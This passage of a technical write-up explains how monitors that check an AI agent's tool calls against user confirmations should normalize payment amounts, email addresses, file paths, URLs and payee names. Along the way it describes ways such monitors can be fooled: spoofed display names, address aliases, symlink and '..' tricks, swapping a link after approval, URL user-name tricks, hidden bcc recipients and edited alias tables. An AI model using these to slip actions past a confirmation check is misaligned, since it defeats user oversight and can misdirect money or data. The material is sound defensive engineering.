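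The type accepts only one notation. Cedar requires a point with at least one digit on each side, so "1500" and "1.500,00" both produce an error. But "1.500" is valid and always means one and a half, even if it came from a German invoice for 1,500 euros. A Cedar decimal also has no currency, so 1.5 euros equals 1.5 dinars unless the policy compares the currencies separately:

```
context.paid.currency == context.confirmed.currency &&
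context.paid.minor == context.confirmed.minor
```

Here `minor` is an integer count of minor units, so the policy doesn't need decimals. This also avoids a problem with Cedar's validator, an optional check that finds errors in a policy before anyone uses it. The validator accepts `decimal()` only with text written in the policy itself, so a policy that converts the amount from a tool call fails validation, although Cedar can still run it. The conversion belongs in the software that prepares the event. An author who converts inside a policy anyway should check how the system treats a policy that ends in an error. If the system skips it, a rule meant to block a payment will let the payment through when the amount is unreadable.

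HashiCorp's policy language Sentinel represents a decimal by its sign, digits and exponent, and can test whether two decimals are equal, including their fractional parts. It can also convert a decimal to an integer, but always rounds down. A policy that compared these integers would treat €1,500.99 and €1,500.00 as the same amount.

### When the final amount differs from the confirmed one

Suppose the user confirms a jacket for €84.00. At checkout the shop adds €4.90 for shipping, and the agent tries to pay €88.90. The amounts are different in any notation, so no canonicalizer should match them, but the user may still want the jacket. The rule's author can insist on the exact amount, set an upper limit or have the monitor ask again:

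| Attempted charge | Exact match with €84.00 | Upper limit of €95.00 | New confirmation after any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| €84.00 | allows | allows | allows without asking |
| €88.90, with shipping | refuses | allows | asks about €88.90 |
| €94.90, with shipping and a price increase of €6.00 | refuses | allows | asks about €94.90 |
| €96.00 | refuses | refuses | asks about €96.00 |
| £84.00 | refuses | refuses | asks about £84.00 |

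An exact match permits only the amount the user saw. It works well if the agent asks for confirmation at the end of checkout, when tax and shipping are known. Kodathala and colleagues note that European payment rules also require an approval to be tied to the exact amount and payee.

The confirmed sum should be the shop's own total, because a monitor that recalculates it may round differently. For example, with three items at €0.99 and 19% tax, rounding the tax on each item gives 3 × €0.19 = €0.57, while rounding it once on the whole order gives €0.56. The totals are then €3.54 and €3.53, so an exact match fails. Stripe also rounds invoices in Ugandan shillings to whole shillings if tax or a coupon has produced a fraction.

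With an upper limit, the confirmed amount b only has to be at least as large as the paid amount a. The currency k must still be the same:

```
□ ∀p ∀a ∀k. ( pay(p, a, k) → ♦ ∃b. ( confirmed_limit(p, b, k) ∧ a ≤ b ) )
```

No canonicalizer can express this condition, because it isn't symmetric. An amount of €88.90 is within a limit of €95.00, but €95.00 exceeds a limit of €88.90.

An upper limit also permits every smaller amount, which is useful when a payment service can't send the full amount. For example, Stripe pays out Hungarian forints only in whole units, so it can pay out 10 forints from a balance of 10.45. An upper limit of 10.45 would allow this payout, which a rule requiring an exact match would block. If the agent is selling something for the user, the rule needs a lower limit instead. With a confirmed upper limit of €300 for a bicycle, the agent could sell it for €5.

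The formula above also allows repeated payments that together exceed the limit. Two charges of €60.00 are each below €95.00 but total €120.00. Kodathala and colleagues point out that a budget works only if the software adds up what the agent has already spent. After the first €60.00, the monitor should allow only another €35.00. MonPoly's withdrawal rule adds up amounts in this way.

The limit in the table also lets the shop raise the price of the jacket and still get paid. A rule can prevent this by checking each part separately, for example by requiring exactly €84.00 for the jacket and allowing up to €6.00 for shipping. The same approach works for a restaurant bill of exactly €40.00 with a tip of up to €8.00. The monitor then needs a trustworthy breakdown of the total, and no part may be negative.

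A new confirmation permits only the new sum, and only after the user has seen it. For the jacket, the window could show "€88.90 instead of €84.00, because of €4.90 shipping". This is the most flexible choice, but it gives the user more prompts to read. Allowing small additions up to a limit, and asking the user about anything above it, keeps the number of prompts down. With a limit of €90.00, the agent could pay for ordinary shipping without asking, but it would need the user's approval for the charge of €94.90.

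When exchange rates change, it matters which currency the user confirmed. Suppose a hotel room costs 400 US dollars and the confirmation window also shows €360, at a rate of €0.90 per dollar. A week later the rate is €0.93, so the room costs €372. A rule that requires an exact match allows the payment if it compares dollar amounts but refuses it if it compares euro amounts. A rule with a limit of €375 allows the payment at €0.93 per dollar but refuses it at €0.94, when the room costs €376.

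A limit in euros protects the user only if the payment tool quotes a binding euro amount before it charges the card. If the tool charges in dollars, the bank converts the amount later, and Stripe warns that the customer's bank or card issuer may add a foreign exchange fee. The monitor doesn't have the bank's rate or the fee, so the window should show $400 as the amount to confirm and mark the euro amount as an estimate.

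## Email addresses and aliases

Every program can convert amounts using the same ISO 4217 list of decimal places. Email has no such list because each mail host decides which spellings of an address lead to the same mailbox. A monitor needs Gmail's rule to determine whether janedoe@gmail.com and jane.doe@gmail.com match.

An address is also distinct from the mailbox it leads to and from the people who read the mail. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), the specification that mail servers follow, defines an address as a string of characters and a mailbox as the place where the mail ends up. A company can rename billing@corp.example to invoices@corp.example without changing the mailbox or its readers, and it can give a new colleague access to the mailbox without changing the address.

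For most rules, "the same recipient" should mean the same mailbox, because that is where the mail tool sends the message. The user may care more about who reads it, but a sender can rarely find that out.

### What the email standard settles

An address consists of a local part, an @ sign and a domain. Domains ignore letter case, so corp.example and CORP.example are the same. Only the receiving host may interpret the local part because, according to Klensin, other machines along the route had long caused problems by modifying it. All other software must preserve the local part's letter case, since some hosts treat "smith" and "Smith" as different users. Klensin discourages hosts from relying on this difference.

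Converting the whole address to lower case is therefore wrong, because it can treat two users as one. Comparing the whole address exactly is also wrong, because it treats CORP.example and corp.example as different domains. In *cert-request rfc822Name check compares whole email address case-sensitively*, ftweedal reported this second bug in a command that checks certificate requests against a user's email addresses.

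A mail relay can obey the standard by passing the local part on unchanged, but a monitor has to compare it with another local part. Mailing-list software has the same problem. When an unsubscribe request comes from Jane@corp.example, the software must decide whether this is the subscriber jane@corp.example, and so whether capitals matter on someone else's host. IETF's *MDAs*, a post to an Internet Engineering Task Force mailing list, uses this case to argue that the rule "has never been true". The rule remains in the 2008 text's successor, *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), which the task force has approved as an Internet Standard, according to IETF's *Protocol Action*.

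Comparing local parts exactly is also a choice, but a safe one for confirmations, because it never merges two users.

### Tags, other alphabets and display names

Many hosts support subaddressing, which lets users add a tag to the local part of their address. In an example from *Sieve Email Filtering* (Murchison, 2008), mail to ken+sieve@example.org goes into user ken's "sieve" mailbox. Murchison also shows addresses with # or -- as the separator, and in the -- format the tag comes before the user's name. Because conventions differ, Murchison warns that splitting an address that belongs to another host can give wrong results.

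A tag can also change where the mail goes, through a script the sender can't see. One of Murchison's sample scripts forwards all mail for ken+foo to ken@example.net, an account on a different host.

Non-English letters create more ways to write the same address. A domain containing them has an equivalent ASCII form, so bücher.example is the same domain as xn--bcher-kva.example, and the monitor should convert domains to ASCII before comparing them. Local parts have no equivalent ASCII form. An "é" in a local part can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look identical on screen. A standard Unicode conversion called NFC turns both into the single character.

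Neither conversion merges look-alike letters, such as a Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а", and neither should, because swapping one for the other gives a different domain with a different owner. The user could still confirm the wrong domain. The confirmation window can help prevent this by showing the ASCII form of any domain that contains unusual letters.

Mail programs often put a display name in front of the address, as in `Joe Smith <jsmith@foo.com>`. Delivery depends only on the part in angle brackets, and the display name can be any text, including somebody else's address:

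```
"alice@corp.example" <mallory@other.example>
```

A monitor that searches this text for the first @ sign will find Alice's confirmed address and let a message to Mallory through. The monitor should use the same address parser as the mail tool and ignore the display name. A name alone isn't enough to identify a recipient. In one of Klensin's examples, a server queried for an ambiguous name lists Joe, Harry and Melvin Smith, and Melvin's address is dweep@foo.com.

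A message can also have several recipients, so the trace needs a separate send event for each one, including cc and bcc recipients. Kodathala and colleagues tested an attack in which the agent emails a report to the user's boss, as requested, but also blind-copies an attacker. The 15 language models they used as approvers all approved the message when they read the agent's description, which left out the blind copy, and all refused it when they saw a card that listed both recipients.

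### Provider rules for dots and plus signs

According to Google's *Dots don't matter in Gmail addresses*, personal Gmail ignores dots in the local part, and nobody can register a dotted version of an existing username. Removing the dots from gmail.com addresses therefore can't make two different users' addresses identical.

Treating the dots in Gmail addresses as significant can be expensive, because a system that compares the text treats each spelling as a new customer. Schneier's *Using Gmail "Dot Addresses" to Commit Fraud* quotes a report on a group of criminals who used dotted versions of Gmail addresses to submit 48 credit card applications at four US financial institutions. They obtained at least $65,000 in credit.

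Personal Gmail also ignores a plus sign and the text after it. Business Insider's *Stop worrying about the period in your Gmail address* quotes a Google help page with an example in which mail to hikingfan+friends@gmail.com reaches hikingfan@gmail.com. The help page also describes someone who gave a political organization an address with the tag "+donation", later received mail from other groups at that address, and set up a filter to delete it. A message to a tagged address can therefore reach the right account without anyone reading it.

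Google's help page states that dots do change a work or school address, so jane.doe@ and janedoe@ can belong to two employees at a company whose domain Google hosts. Plus signs still work as tags. In *Create task-specific email addresses*, Campbell tells users of Google's business service that cassy@solarmora.com also receives mail for cassy+news@solarmora.com.

Dots distinguish addresses at live.com, one of Microsoft's consumer domains. A participant in ICANN's *Normalisation norms* (2017) verified that mark.svancarek@live.com and marksvancarek@live.com are not the same. In *Normalizing Email Addresses for minFraud*, the fraud-detection company MaxMind treats a hyphen as the start of a tag at Yahoo, and treats alias@user.fastmail.com as user@fastmail.com.

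The domain name alone doesn't show which of these rules applies. Nothing in "solarmora.com" indicates that Google hosts its mail. The monitor could look up the domain's mail exchanger record, which names the server that accepts its mail, but Klensin points out that this server may be a relay or a gateway to another system. For example, the record may name a spam filter that passes the mail on to Google. Even if the monitor identifies the right host, it can't detect whether Ken has a script that forwards mail for ken+foo.

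### Four normalizers on six addresses

Published normalizers handle these differences in incompatible ways. Four of them, from strictest to loosest, are:

- **XACML**, a language for access policies from the standards body OASIS, converts only the domain to lower case and then compares the text exactly.
- **Agent Step-Up**, the approval gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, converts the whole address to lower case and international domains to ASCII.
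- **UID2**, a system for recognizing people across websites for advertising, converts the whole address to lower case. For gmail.com only, UID2's *Normalization and Encoding* also removes dots and plus tags.
- **MaxMind** does all of this, removes plus tags at every domain outside Yahoo, and replaces some domains with equivalents, such as googlemail.com with gmail.com.

Suppose the user has confirmed the address in the first column and the agent sends to the one in the second. Here old.example is a host that distinguishes capitals, and Ken's script forwards mail for ken+foo to another host:

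| Confirmed | In the call | Same mailbox? | XACML | Agent Step-Up | UID2 | MaxMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| janedoe@gmail.com | JaneDoe@GMAIL.com | yes | false mismatch | correct | correct | correct |
| janedoe@gmail.com | jane.doe@gmail.com | yes | false mismatch | false mismatch | correct | correct |
| janedoe@gmail.com | janedoe@googlemail.com | yes | false mismatch | false mismatch | false mismatch | correct |
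| cassy@solarmora.com | cassy+news@solarmora.com | yes | false mismatch | false mismatch | false mismatch | correct |
| ken@example.com | ken+foo@example.com | no | correct | correct | correct | false match |
| smith@old.example | Smith@old.example | no | correct | false match | false match | false match |

XACML accepts none of the six pairs as matches, which is wrong for four of them. MaxMind accepts all six, which is wrong for two. In a confirmation rule, though, MaxMind's errors are worse because they let through calls with addresses the user did not confirm. XACML's errors block calls that should be allowed, and the agent can usually recover by writing the address as the user confirmed it. In a blocking rule, XACML would be the dangerous choice because its errors would let through calls that should be blocked.

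These differences fit what each system is for. If UID2 confuses two people, one of them sees the wrong advertisement, whereas a false match in an access policy can give a stranger access. When XACML's designers debated case sensitivity in 2002, Polar noted in *x500Name-match and rfc822Name-match specifications* that their equality test then converted the whole address to lower case, and asked whether to change it. The proposal under discussion, OASIS's *x500Name-match and rfc822Name-match specifications*, acknowledged that many mail systems ignore case in the local part but kept it case-sensitive, as the email standard requires. The current equality test also treats the local part as case-sensitive.

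MaxMind also corrects typing errors. For example, it changes 123gmail.com to gmail.com. This helps detect fraud but is unsafe for checking confirmations. If the user has confirmed janedoe@gmail.com and the agent writes to janedoe@123gmail.com, the two addresses match after correction, but the mail tool sends the message to whoever owns 123gmail.com.

### Forwarding, shared mailboxes and distribution lists

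Two addresses can belong to the same account even when their spelling doesn't show it. Since 2026, Gmail users in the United States have been able to change their address and keep the old one as an alternative, according to TechRepublic's *Gmail Finally Lets You Change Your Email Address Without Losing Anything*. If janedoe@gmail.com becomes jmiller@gmail.com, both addresses reach the same person. A user who blocked the old address would probably want to block the new one too, but no normalizer can connect them.

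Google does prevent the opposite problem, in which an old address passes to a new person. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that users can't choose an address that someone else used and then deleted. A company, however, can reassign bob@example.com to another Bob.

Forwarding is just as hard to detect. A server that knows a recipient's new address may report it to the sender, or it may instead forward the message and return an ordinary success code. Klensin describes such silent forwarding as common. The people with access to a mailbox can also change. Google's *Overview* describes delegated email, which lets one person read and send mail on behalf of another. If Alice delegates her mailbox to an assistant, a message to her confirmed address may reach a reader the user has never heard of.

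When a message is sent to a distribution list, the server replaces the list's address with those of its members. Suppose that on Monday the user confirms a message about salaries to team@corp.example, whose members are Alice, Bob and Chen. On Wednesday an administrator adds Dana, an outside contractor, and on Thursday the agent sends the message. The confirmed and executed addresses are identical, so even a rule that requires literal equality allows the message, and Dana reads it.

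To catch this, the software has to store the members at confirmation and compare them with the members when the agent sends. If R(x, t) is the set of mailboxes that address x reaches at time t, the condition is:

```
R(x, time of sending) ⊆ R(x, time of confirmation)
```

The sign ⊆ means that every member of the first set is also in the second. The condition still holds if Chen leaves the list, but fails if Dana joins. Like the upper limit on an amount, this condition isn't symmetric, so no canonicalizer can express it. Storing only a hash of the member list wouldn't be enough either, because you can use it to detect a change but not to tell whether someone joined or left. A list can contain other lists, so the software has to expand it until only individual mailboxes remain.

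Mailing lists also affect blocking rules. If the user has blocked Bob and the agent writes to team@corp.example, a list that includes him, Bob gets the message even though the two addresses don't match. The monitor should compare each blocked address with the addresses of the list's members as well as with the list's own address.

All this works only for lists the company manages. The mail protocol's EXPN command requests a list's members from a server, but servers can reject the command. Klensin advises using the replies only to diagnose problems. Some mail systems tried to expand lists in advance to avoid sending anyone the same message twice, which Klensin considers nearly impossible to do consistently.

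When sending a notice to all staff, the user confirms the list itself, just as they do when paging whichever engineer is on call. The window should make this clear, for example by showing "everyone on staff@corp.example at the time of sending".

### A procedure for comparing addresses

1. **Always normalize what the standards settle.** Parse the recipient fields with the mail tool's parser and record one event per recipient. Discard the display name, trim surrounding spaces, convert the domain to ASCII and lower case, and apply NFC to the local part. Refuse any address that the parser can't read. Leave the capitals, dots and tags in the local part alone, and give them to the mail tool unchanged.

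2. **Apply provider rules only where the provider is known.** For gmail.com and googlemail.com, ignore case and dots, remove plus tags and use one domain name. For a company domain, use only rules that its administrator has confirmed. Keep these rules in a table with a version number, because providers change them. For all other hosts, ignoring case or tags belongs only in the loose form that the monitor uses for blocks, not in the strict form for confirmations.

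3. **Look up the company's own addresses in its directory.** The directory shows which addresses are aliases of one account, who is on a list and, if the company records it, who has access to a shared mailbox. The software should look this up at confirmation and again before sending. The result can still be slightly out of date, since Google's *Add or delete an alternate email address (email alias)* warns that changes to an alias can take up to 24 hours.

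4. **Ask the user about what remains.** This includes a new member on a confirmed list, an outside list whose members the company can't see, and a new spelling at a host whose rules are unknown. For a list, the question should name the new member: "Dana has joined team@corp.example since you confirmed this message. Send it anyway?"

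## File paths and URLs

A monitor can query the operating system to find out which file a path leads to, but it usually can't query a mail host to find out which mailbox an address leads to. The file result is valid only at that moment, and only if the monitor resolves the path the same way as the tool that will open the file. URLs are more like email addresses, because the server determines what each one refers to.

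### How a path leads to a file

Suppose an agent works in the folder /work/project, which contains a file called summary.txt and a symbolic link called latest. The link is a small file that holds another path, /archive/2025/q4. The user has confirmed that the agent may overwrite /work/project/summary.txt. The agent then calls its file tool with the path `./latest/../summary.txt`.

According to Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, Linux looks up such a path one component at a time, from left to right:

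| Component | What Linux does | Where it is now |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | begins in the working directory, because the path has no leading slash | /work/project |
| `.` | stays in the same folder | /work/project |
| `latest` | finds a symbolic link and follows it | /archive/2025/q4 |
| `..` | goes to the parent folder | /archive/2025 |
| `summary.txt` | finds a file | /archive/2025/summary.txt |

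The tool therefore overwrites a file in the archive that the user never confirmed.

The file that a relative path refers to also depends on the working directory. A program inherits this directory from the program that started it and can change it later, so the monitor and the tool may be in different folders. If the user confirms "report.txt" while the tool is in /work/a, and the tool later runs in /work/b, the confirmed and executed paths are identical as text but refer to different files. Each event should record the tool's working directory along with the path.

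The shell expands some shorthand that the operating system does not. It expands `~/notes.txt` to a file in the user's home folder, but a Python program that opens the same text looks for a folder named "~" in its working directory. A monitor that always expands the tilde would therefore get the wrong path for the Python program.

### Removing ".." before following a link

Many programs simplify paths as text, without looking at the disk. Python's function `normpath`, for example, turns `A//B`, `A/./B` and `A/foo/../B` all into `A/B`. It would shorten the agent's path like this:

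```
/work/project/./latest/../summary.txt
/work/project/latest/../summary.txt
/work/project/summary.txt
```

The last step removes "latest/.." as if latest were an ordinary folder. The result equals the confirmed path, so the monitor allows the call and the tool overwrites the file in the archive. According to Python's *os.path*, this simplification may change the meaning of a path containing symbolic links. The function `abspath` has the same problem, because on most systems it only adds the working directory and then calls `normpath`.

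The function `realpath` follows the links and returns /archive/2025/summary.txt, so the monitor finds no confirmation and refuses. But the default mode of `realpath` is not strict enough for a permission check. When it reaches a component that is missing or that it isn't allowed to read, it appends the rest of the path unchanged, so the result may still contain links. A monitor with fewer access rights than the tool could therefore leave a link unresolved that the tool then follows.

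In strict mode, `realpath` raises an error instead, and the monitor should treat that error as a refusal. Strict mode also rejects every path to a file the agent is about to create, so Python 3.14 added a setting that allows missing files but still raises all other errors.

Limits on following symbolic links can also differ. Linux follows up to 40 in one path, while Liu and colleagues describe a command checker, CARE, that follows them only to a bounded depth. A monitor that stops earlier than the operating system should refuse the path, because a partly resolved path is not a canonical form.

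A monitor should not follow symbolic links if the tool simplifies the path as text before opening the file. Such a tool would overwrite /work/project/summary.txt, as the user confirmed, but a monitor that uses `realpath` would block the call. The monitor's developer has to check the tool's code to choose the right function.

### When two names lead to one file

Whether two names count as the same file also depends on the operation. Reading `latest` follows the link to the archive, but deleting `latest` removes only the link. So for a deletion, the monitor should resolve the folders in the path but not the last component. A slash at the end, as in `latest/`, makes Linux follow the link. `normpath` removes that slash, so it merges two paths that can refer to different things.

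A hard link is a second name for a file, and it works the same way as the first. Suppose the user has forbidden changes to /work/payroll.csv, and /work/copy.csv is a hard link to the same file. Neither path contains a symbolic link, so `realpath` returns both unchanged and the monitor finds no match. It therefore allows a write to copy.csv, which also changes the contents of payroll.csv.

Python's `samefile` detects this case by comparing the device and i-node number, which together identify a file on a machine. It raises an error if either file doesn't exist. It is the wrong test for deletions, because deleting copy.csv leaves payroll.csv intact. A rule about changing files should compare the device and i-node number, and a rule about deleting them should compare the folder and file name.

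Letter case and Unicode form depend on the file system. With the usual settings, this is how many files a folder can hold under each pair of names:

| Pair of names | Linux (ext4) | Windows (NTFS) | macOS (APFS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report.txt and report.txt | two | one | one |
| café.txt with "é" as one character, and as "e" plus an accent | two | two | one |

Lowercasing every path would produce false matches on Linux, while comparing exact text would produce false mismatches on Windows and macOS. Thaler expects such mismatches to be common wherever a file system ignores case. Python's `normcase` helps only on Windows, where it changes letters to lower case and forward slashes to backslashes. On macOS it returns the path unchanged, although the disk probably ignores case.

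For an existing file, the monitor can compare device and i-node numbers instead of applying these rules itself, because the file system has already applied its own rules to find the file. A new file has no i-node, so the monitor can resolve the folder and compare the file name itself. It can require an exact match when checking a confirmation and ignore differences in case and accent encoding when checking a block.

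Windows has some path spellings of its own. `C:\PROGRA~1` is an old short form of `C:\Program Files`, and `realpath` expands it to the full name. `C:report.txt`, without a backslash, starts from the current folder on drive C, so it usually refers to a different file than `C:\report.txt`. Names such as NUL refer to devices, and a monitor should refuse them.

### Approving a folder

Users often approve a whole folder, because confirming every file would take too long. The rule then needs a test of whether file f lies inside folder d:

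```
□ ∀f. ( write(f) → ♦ ∃d. ( approved_folder(d) ∧ inside(f, d) ) )
```

No canonicalizer can express this relation, just as none can express the upper limit on a payment. The monitor still has to canonicalize both paths before comparing them, or `/work/../etc/hosts` will seem to lie inside `/work`.

To check whether file f is inside the approved folder d, the rule should split both paths at the slashes and compare whole components. If it only checked whether the text of f begins with the text of d, approving /work would also approve /work-old, because "/work-old/notes.txt" begins with "/work". Comparing components rejects this file because its first component is "work-old", not "work".

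Python's functions for the two kinds of comparison have confusingly similar names. For /usr/lib and /usr/local/lib, `commonprefix` returns "/usr/l", which is not a folder on either path, and `commonpath` returns "/usr". With canonical paths, f lies inside d if `commonpath([d, f])` equals d. Python 3.15 deprecates `commonprefix` because it makes this kind of vulnerability easy to introduce. *Deprecate confusing APIs like os.path.commonprefix()* (Larson, 2026) traces the function back to 1991 and reports that it caused security problems even in programs written to prevent them.

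One of those programs was pip, the standard installer for Python packages, which many coding agents run. Its code for unpacking downloads compared paths character by character, a vulnerability tracked as CVE-2026-1703. *Use os.path.commonpath() instead of commonprefix()* (Larson, 2026) fixed it by changing one line to use `commonpath`.

Tools can also leave the approved folder when they build a path. If the agent supplies "/etc/hosts" for x, `os.path.join("/work", x)` discards "/work" and returns "/etc/hosts", so the monitor has to test the joined path.

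When an agent acts on a whole folder, the monitor should refuse if either the target path or a blocked path contains the other. Suppose the user has blocked /work/private and the agent asks to delete /work with everything in it. A rule that only checks whether the target lies in a blocked folder would permit the deletion, because /work is not inside /work/private.

### Links that change after the check

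Suppose the user approves the folder /work/out, and the agent calls a tool to write /work/out/report.txt. The monitor resolves the path, finds no symbolic links and allows the call. Before the tool opens the file, another program replaces the folder with a symbolic link to /home/ana/private. The tool then writes to Ana's private folder, although every comparison was correct when the monitor made it.

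Kodathala and colleagues tested an agent that swaps a link after the user approves it. The attack succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session or consisted of a one-time code, and never when the approval was tied to the exact call. They also cite GhostApproval, a 2026 report by the security company Wiz on coding agents whose approval dialog showed one path while a symbolic link led to another. The fix is to resolve the link first and display the real destination.

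Storing the resolved path as text reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because someone can still replace one of its folders with a link. The full remedy is to open the file first, check the open file, and then write to that same open file. A program refers to an open file or folder by a handle, which keeps pointing to the same object even if someone renames it or puts a link in its place. On Linux the procedure looks like this:

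1. When the user approves /work/out, the software opens the folder and keeps the handle.
2. For each call, it opens the requested file with `openat2`, starting from that handle instead of from the text "/work/out".
3. It sets the flag RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS, so that Linux refuses any path with a link among its folders, and RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, which makes the approved folder the root for this lookup. Since nothing lies above the root, ".." can't lead out of the folder.
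4. It reads the device and i-node number from the open file and, if the rule concerns a particular file, compares them with the confirmed ones.
5. The tool writes through the open handle and never looks up the path again.

The software must not empty the file when opening it for writing, as many programs do, because the check happens after the file is opened. It can also set RESOLVE_NO_XDEV, which stops the lookup from crossing mount points, the places where another disk appears inside a folder. Mounting a disk there can change which file a path leads to, even if the path contains no links.

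Linux deletes a file by its name in a folder, not through a handle to the open file, so another program could still put a different file under that name just before the deletion. The handle to the folder at least limits the damage to the approved folder.

The checking software can do all this only if it runs on the machine that holds the files. Agent Step-Up, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, resolves symbolic links only when it runs on the same machine as the program that executes the calls.

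### The ladder of URL comparisons

A URL such as `https://shop.example:443/orders?id=7#top` consists of a scheme (https), a host, an optional port, a path, a query after the question mark and a fragment after the hash sign. Berners-Lee (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, arranges the ways of comparing URLs as a ladder. Each step takes more work than the one before and leaves fewer false mismatches:

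| Step | How a false match can arise | False mismatch that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the characters | "/orders" without a host can belong to two different sites | `HTTP://www.EXAMPLE.com/` and `http://www.example.com/` |
| Apply the syntax rules for all URLs | the software decodes too much, so `/a%2Fb` matches `/a/b` | `http://example.com` and `http://example.com:80/` |
| Apply the rules of the scheme | the software applies one scheme's default port to another scheme | `http://example.com/data` and `http://example.com/data/`, where the first redirects to the second |
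| Learn from the server's redirects | the server later changes the redirect | two domains that serve the same page |

The syntax rules change the scheme and host to lower case but keep the case of the path. They also decode percent codes that stand for ordinary characters, such as `%63` for "c", and remove "." and "..". The order matters because `%2E` stands for a dot. Decoding `/public/%2E%2E/admin` gives `/public/../admin`, and removing ".." then gives `/admin`. A canonicalizer that tries to remove ".." before decoding returns `/public/../admin`. A second pass would change that to `/admin`, so the function isn't idempotent.

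Under the URL standard, software removes ".." from a path by editing the text. This method can give the wrong result for file paths, but it is safe for URLs because a URL path has no symbolic links for the client to follow. The software must separate the query from the path first. In `/go?next=a/../b`, the dots belong to the query and must stay.

The scheme's rules also include a default port of 80 for http and treat an empty path as "/". They don't allow a program to drop a lone question mark, so `http://example.com/?` remains different from `http://example.com/`. Web crawlers use the redirect step to avoid fetching pages twice. A confirmation rule should stop before that step, because a server can change its redirects later.

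Comparing two URLs by looking up their hosts' IP addresses can match unrelated websites, because these often share a server. Java's URL class, for example, treats two host names as equal if they have the same IP address. Thaler adds that the results of such lookups can depend on the requester's location, and that the lookups can reveal security decisions to anyone who observes the network.

The ladder is designed to avoid false matches, even if that causes some false mismatches. This suits confirmations, but, as Thaler points out, it makes URLs a poor basis for blocking. If the user has blocked the server 10.0.1.2, an agent may be able to reach it as `10.0.258` or `0xA000102`, which many network functions read as the same address. A monitor should convert numerical hosts to their binary form before it checks a block.

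A prefix test is even more dangerous for hosts than for folders. `https://docs.example` is also a prefix of `https://docs.example.other.test/`, which the owner of `other.test` controls, and of `https://docs.example@other.test/`, where `docs.example` is a user name and the host is `other.test`. The monitor should compare the whole host, refuse URLs with user names, and apply the component test only to the path.

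### Dropping the fragment or the query

Browsers don't send the fragment to the server, so Berners-Lee leaves it out when comparing URLs to decide on a network request. All the programs involved have to do the same. In an example from Thaler, a company's software counts fragments and its service provider's software ignores them. An employee named Chuck registers the account name "alice#stuff", which the company treats as new, and receives an access token for it. The provider drops "#stuff" and lets Chuck into Alice's account. Fragments can also matter when an agent operates a browser, because a script on the page can read and act on them.

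The query string is different because it does reach the server and often determines what happens there. Suppose the user confirms the first of these requests and the agent sends the second:

```
https://shop.example/cancel?order=7001
https://shop.example/cancel?order=7002
```

If URLs for cancelling different orders differ only in their query strings, a canonicalizer that drops the query turns them all into `https://shop.example/cancel`, so one confirmation permits cancelling every order in the shop. The same mistake can leak data, because a confirmed search for "weather" would also permit a request to the same address with a customer's records in the query.

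Kodathala and colleagues state that Agent Step-Up reduces URLs to scheme, host, port and path before it computes the digest, a short cryptographic hash that the user approves. They don't describe what happens to the query. If the gateway drops it, both cancellations have the same digest. The agent still couldn't swap the order after a single approval, because the gateway executes the call it has stored, not the one the agent sends later. But users can also allow similar calls in advance, and such a permission requires the URL to stay the same. If the query is dropped, a permission for order 7001 would also cover order 7002.

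For confirmations, the canonical form should keep the query exactly as written, including the order of its fields, because servers can treat `?a=1&b=2` and `?b=2&a=1` differently. A developer who knows how a particular server treats them can add a rule for that server. The confirmation should also cover the request method and body, since the same URL can display an order with one method and delete it with another.

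Even when the agent requests exactly the URL that was confirmed, the server can redirect the request to a different one. Many web tools follow redirects automatically, and the monitor doesn't receive the second request unless the tool reports it. Developers should turn off automatic redirects and have the tool submit each new URL as a separate call, so that the rule applies to it too.

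## People, payees and other named parties

An operating system can look up which file a path leads to, and a web server determines what a URL refers to, but nothing comparable exists for a company name like "Nordwind". The software has to work out which company the name refers to from whatever comes with it, such as a city or an account number. Database researchers call the task of deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same person, company, account or service entity resolution.

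### Identifiers before names

Comparing the confirmed party with the executed one is easiest when both descriptions contain an identifier that belongs to only one party. For a bank transfer, this is the IBAN, the international form of an account number. According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), earlier EU law used only the IBAN to judge whether a bank had paid the right payee, and banks did not have to check the name. If an agent's call combines the name "Nordwind GmbH" with an attacker's IBAN, the attacker gets the money. A rule that compares names would allow this call, but one that compares IBANs would find no matching confirmation.

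IBANs are also simple to normalize. The software removes the spaces, capitalizes the letters and verifies the two check digits, which catch any single mistyped digit but not a valid IBAN that belongs to somebody else.

A customer number is safe to compare only together with the system that issued it. Customer 1042 in the web shop and customer 1042 in the accounting software are probably different people, so the canonical form should be a pair such as ("shop", 1042).

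An IBAN identifies an account, and a company can have several. This isn't a problem for a confirmation rule, because the user approved one particular account. But blocking one IBAN doesn't stop a payment to another of the company's accounts, so a blocking rule should also store an identifier of the company itself. SEPAmail's *IPR (Instant Payment Regulation)* lists three that banks can check in place of a company's name: a tax number, a European unique identifier and an LEI (a 20-character code for legal entities).

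### Alias tables

Users rarely type identifiers. They write "Nordwind" or "prod", and an alias table links these names to identifiers. In Faramesh, for example, an entry gives "prod" and "production" the same canonical form. An alias table can link names with no letters in common and keep apart names that differ by one letter.

A wrong entry does more damage where requests share an approval. When a person has to approve an action, Faramesh holds every request with the same canonical form and gives them all the same answer. In a test by Fatmi, 500 requests waited for one approval and all received it. Sharing an answer is correct for copies of one request, but if an entry wrongly maps "prod-eu" to "production", approving a deployment to production also releases one to the European servers.

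Anyone who can edit the alias table can redirect payments. If someone changes the account behind "Nordwind GmbH", the user sees the usual name in the confirmation window and approves a payment to the new account. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes similar frauds against human payers, in which criminals combine the name of a payee the payer knows with an account number they chose themselves. For an agent, an invoice announcing "new bank details" is in effect a request to edit the table.

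The agent should therefore have no write access to the table. It can propose a change, which a person then checks with the supplier, using a phone number that was already on file. If the software records each edit as an event, a confirmation rule can cover the edits too:

```
□ ∀n ∀i. ( set_alias(n, i) → ♦ confirmed_alias(n, i) )
```

Here n is the name and i the identifier it will refer to.

Some changes are legitimate. Suppose "prod" refers to one group of servers, cluster-17, until an administrator moves it to cluster-22 on 9 December. Overwriting the old entry would falsify the past, because an auditor who later looked up a restart of "prod" on 8 December would find cluster-22. The administrator should close the old entry and add a new one:

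| Alias | Refers to | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| prod | cluster-17 | 1 March | 9 December |
| prod | cluster-22 | 9 December | |

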